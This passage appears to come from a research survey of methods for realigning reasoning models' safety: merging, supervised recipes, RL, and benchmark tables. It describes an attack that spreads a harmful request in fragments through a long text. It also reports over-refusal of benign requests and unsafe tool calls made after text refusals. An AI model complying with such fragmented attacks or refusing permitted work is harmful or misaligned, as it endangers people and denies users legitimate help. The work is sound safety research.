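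SafeMERGE is more selective, restoring only the layers whose changes deviate too far from a safety-aligned model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) also tested two versions of an older method, RESTA, on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The version that uses simple averaging preserved performance on medical questions but left the model much more harmful. The version that merges only part of the weight changes made the model safer but worse at those questions.

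Those experiments used ordinary chat models. *ReasonAny* (2026) applies merging to reasoning models, combining safety-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models with R1-distilled ones and with QwQ-32B-Preview. This approach carries a risk, since Qiu's merged model had the best overall average but failed on safety. Merging takes little compute, so a developer can test many values of λ for safety as well as reasoning.

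### The recipes side by side

Chen and colleagues, who developed the RL method Beacon, compared most of these recipes on the same tests. Their average safety error is the mean of the harmful response rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak and the refusal rate on benign XSTest requests. The reasoning average covers AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, safety error | Qwen3-4B, benign refused | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | R1-distilled Llama 8B, safety error | R1-distilled Llama 8B, benign refused | R1-distilled Llama 8B, reasoning |
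|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.58 | 0.8 | 74.47 | 39.10 | 0.4 | 67.68 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.11 | 32.0 | 74.29 | 28.91 | 50.0 | 62.94 |
| SafeChain | 31.64 | 2.0 | 73.93 | 33.72 | 1.6 | 64.07 |
| STAR-1 | 20.36 | 6.8 | 74.62 | 13.59 | 12.0 | 64.51 |
| GRPO | 24.94 | 0.8 | 75.70 | 16.12 | 25.6 | 63.33 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.05 | 2.8 | 77.18 | 19.09 | 1.6 | 67.57 |
| Beacon | 1.69 | 1.2 | 78.02 | 6.27 | 0.4 | 67.94 |

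On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe is far safer than the other supervised recipes and does not reduce reasoning performance. On the distilled Llama model, STAR-1 is safer than ThinkSafe, mainly because the ThinkSafe model gave harmful responses to 27% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 4% for the STAR-1 model. But the STAR-1 model refused more benign requests and lost 3 points on reasoning. ThinkSafe can only draw out safe behavior that the model already has, and a distilled model that rarely refuses may have less of it.

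DirectRefusal reduced Qwen3-4B's harmful responses on all three tests, but its error is higher than the untrained model's because over-refusal also counts as an error. With GRPO, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8% to 32%, which is odd because the same method halved the rate on Qwen3-8B.

The comparison is not entirely even. Chen and colleagues apparently reused the supervised methods' scores from *ThinkSafe*, since the numbers are the same. Beacon also trains on ThinkSafe's data and imitates its safe responses, so its results show more about what RL can add to that recipe than about what RL can do alone. *ThinkSafe* used adapters throughout, which may have weakened the older recipes. In its tests, the R1-distilled Qwen 7B gave harmful responses to 48% of StrongREJECT prompts after STAR-1 training. In Zhang and colleagues' Self-ReSET experiments, the same combination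 was safe 98% of the time.

Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training answers and judged whether the responses in the table were harmful, which could have favoured ThinkSafe. That doesn't seem to explain ThinkSafe's success, because its safety error on Qwen3-8B was similar with other judges, at 4.5% with Llama Guard, 5.3% with GPT-6 and 4.9% with human graders.

Supervised repair is also faster than RL. On Qwen3-0.6B, *ThinkSafe* took about 3 hours, including generating the training data, while GRPO took 21 hours. ThinkSafe had a lower safety error than GRPO (29.7% against 37.0%), but its reasoning average was 1.7 points lower. A ThinkSafe variant with a forward KL penalty on benign answers took about 3.5 hours, reduced the safety error to 26.4%, and almost closed the reasoning gap.

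Most of this evidence comes from distilled models, including the smaller Qwen3 models, which learned largely from larger ones. A model trained with a long RLVR run may have retained more of its safety behavior, which would help a method like ThinkSafe. Its reasoning may also be easier or harder to damage, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

### How deep the repair goes

Realignment can change a model's behaviour with very little data. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten STAR-1 examples, and its share of safe responses rose from 38% to 98%. But the share of benign XSTest requests it answered fell from 100% to 30%. Since ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous, this result suggests that the model already recognised harmful requests and learned a habit of refusing, which it then applied too widely.

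#### Harmful aims spread across a long text

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether safety training covers aims that a request never states. They split harmful requests into fragments, none of which contains the whole aim, and placed them in a long text. They ended with a neutrally worded question asking for the complete procedure that the fragments describe. As a control, they inserted the whole request in one piece.

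They tested R1-distilled Qwen 7B and two safety-tuned versions. One used STAR-1, and the other used SafePath, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with a sentence about safety. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest harm score.

| Model | Safe, request in one piece | Safe, request in fragments | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
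| with SafePath | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| with STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

The STAR-1 and SafePath versions both handled complete requests perfectly. On fragmented requests, the STAR-1 version failed nearly half the time, and the SafePath version did better. Some of that improvement may come from indiscriminate refusal, since the SafePath version also refused 41% of benign requests. Testing both versions on a matching set of harmless fragmented requests would show how much.

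*ThinkSafe* reports very different over-refusal rates than the other study for the same starting model and recipes, with 0.0% for SafePath and 2.4% for STAR-1. Both studies used XSTest, but the trained checkpoints and the judges may have differed. A recipe's side effects evidently depend on how developers apply it, so they should measure over-refusal on their own repaired model.

#### Refusal that disappears before the answer

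A model can also recognise harm while reasoning and still comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear classifier to predict refusal from a model's hidden states, then applied it at every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

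The classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score during reasoning could reflect a harmful topic rather than a tendency to refuse. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%, which is stronger evidence than the classifier scores.

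The study covers both RLVR-trained and distilled models. Phi and Qwen3 thinking models, which it groups with the RLVR-trained ones, showed little or no cliff. This result doesn't show that RL prevents the problem, because their developers may also have given them better safety training.

To repair the model, Yin and colleagues selected the 700 training examples, out of 40,000, with the largest drop between the refusal score during reasoning and the score at the end. Training the R1-distilled Llama 8B on these examples reduced successful attacks on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% and lowered its MMLU-Pro score by one point. Training on the full set reduced successful attacks to 2.5% but lowered the MMLU-Pro score by two points. The main comparison doesn't include a random set of 700, which might have worked nearly as well, since ten examples were enough to change s1.1-7B.

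#### From refusing to acting

Models increasingly act through tools, and a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out with a tool. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five ordinary instruction-following models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in conversation led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, and adding safety reminders to the system prompt lowered it to 39%. The requests with tools also named specific tools to use, so the difference reflects wording as well as access to tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found a similar gap in six frontier models.

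Both studies show that a refusal in text is poor evidence that a model will act safely. Neither tested a model before and after realignment, so they don't show whether realignment also makes tool calls safer. The main realignment methods teach refusals in text, and *ThinkSafe* tested only single questions.

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) doubt that more refusal training can help. They argue that whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user has authorised, which the text may not reveal. For example, deleting a record can be routine for one user and forbidden for another. They conclude that training alone can't make actions safe, which implies that developers also need controls outside the model.

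In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about training. Their method, MOSAIC, makes an agent plan, check whether the next step is safe, and then act or refuse. The agent learns through RL from comparisons between pairs of complete task attempts, so training covers its actions. They applied MOSAIC to three models, including the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and tested them on harmful tasks, hidden instructions, privacy leaks and ordinary tool use. A developer repairing a reasoning model for use as an agent would need to run tests like these before and after the repair.
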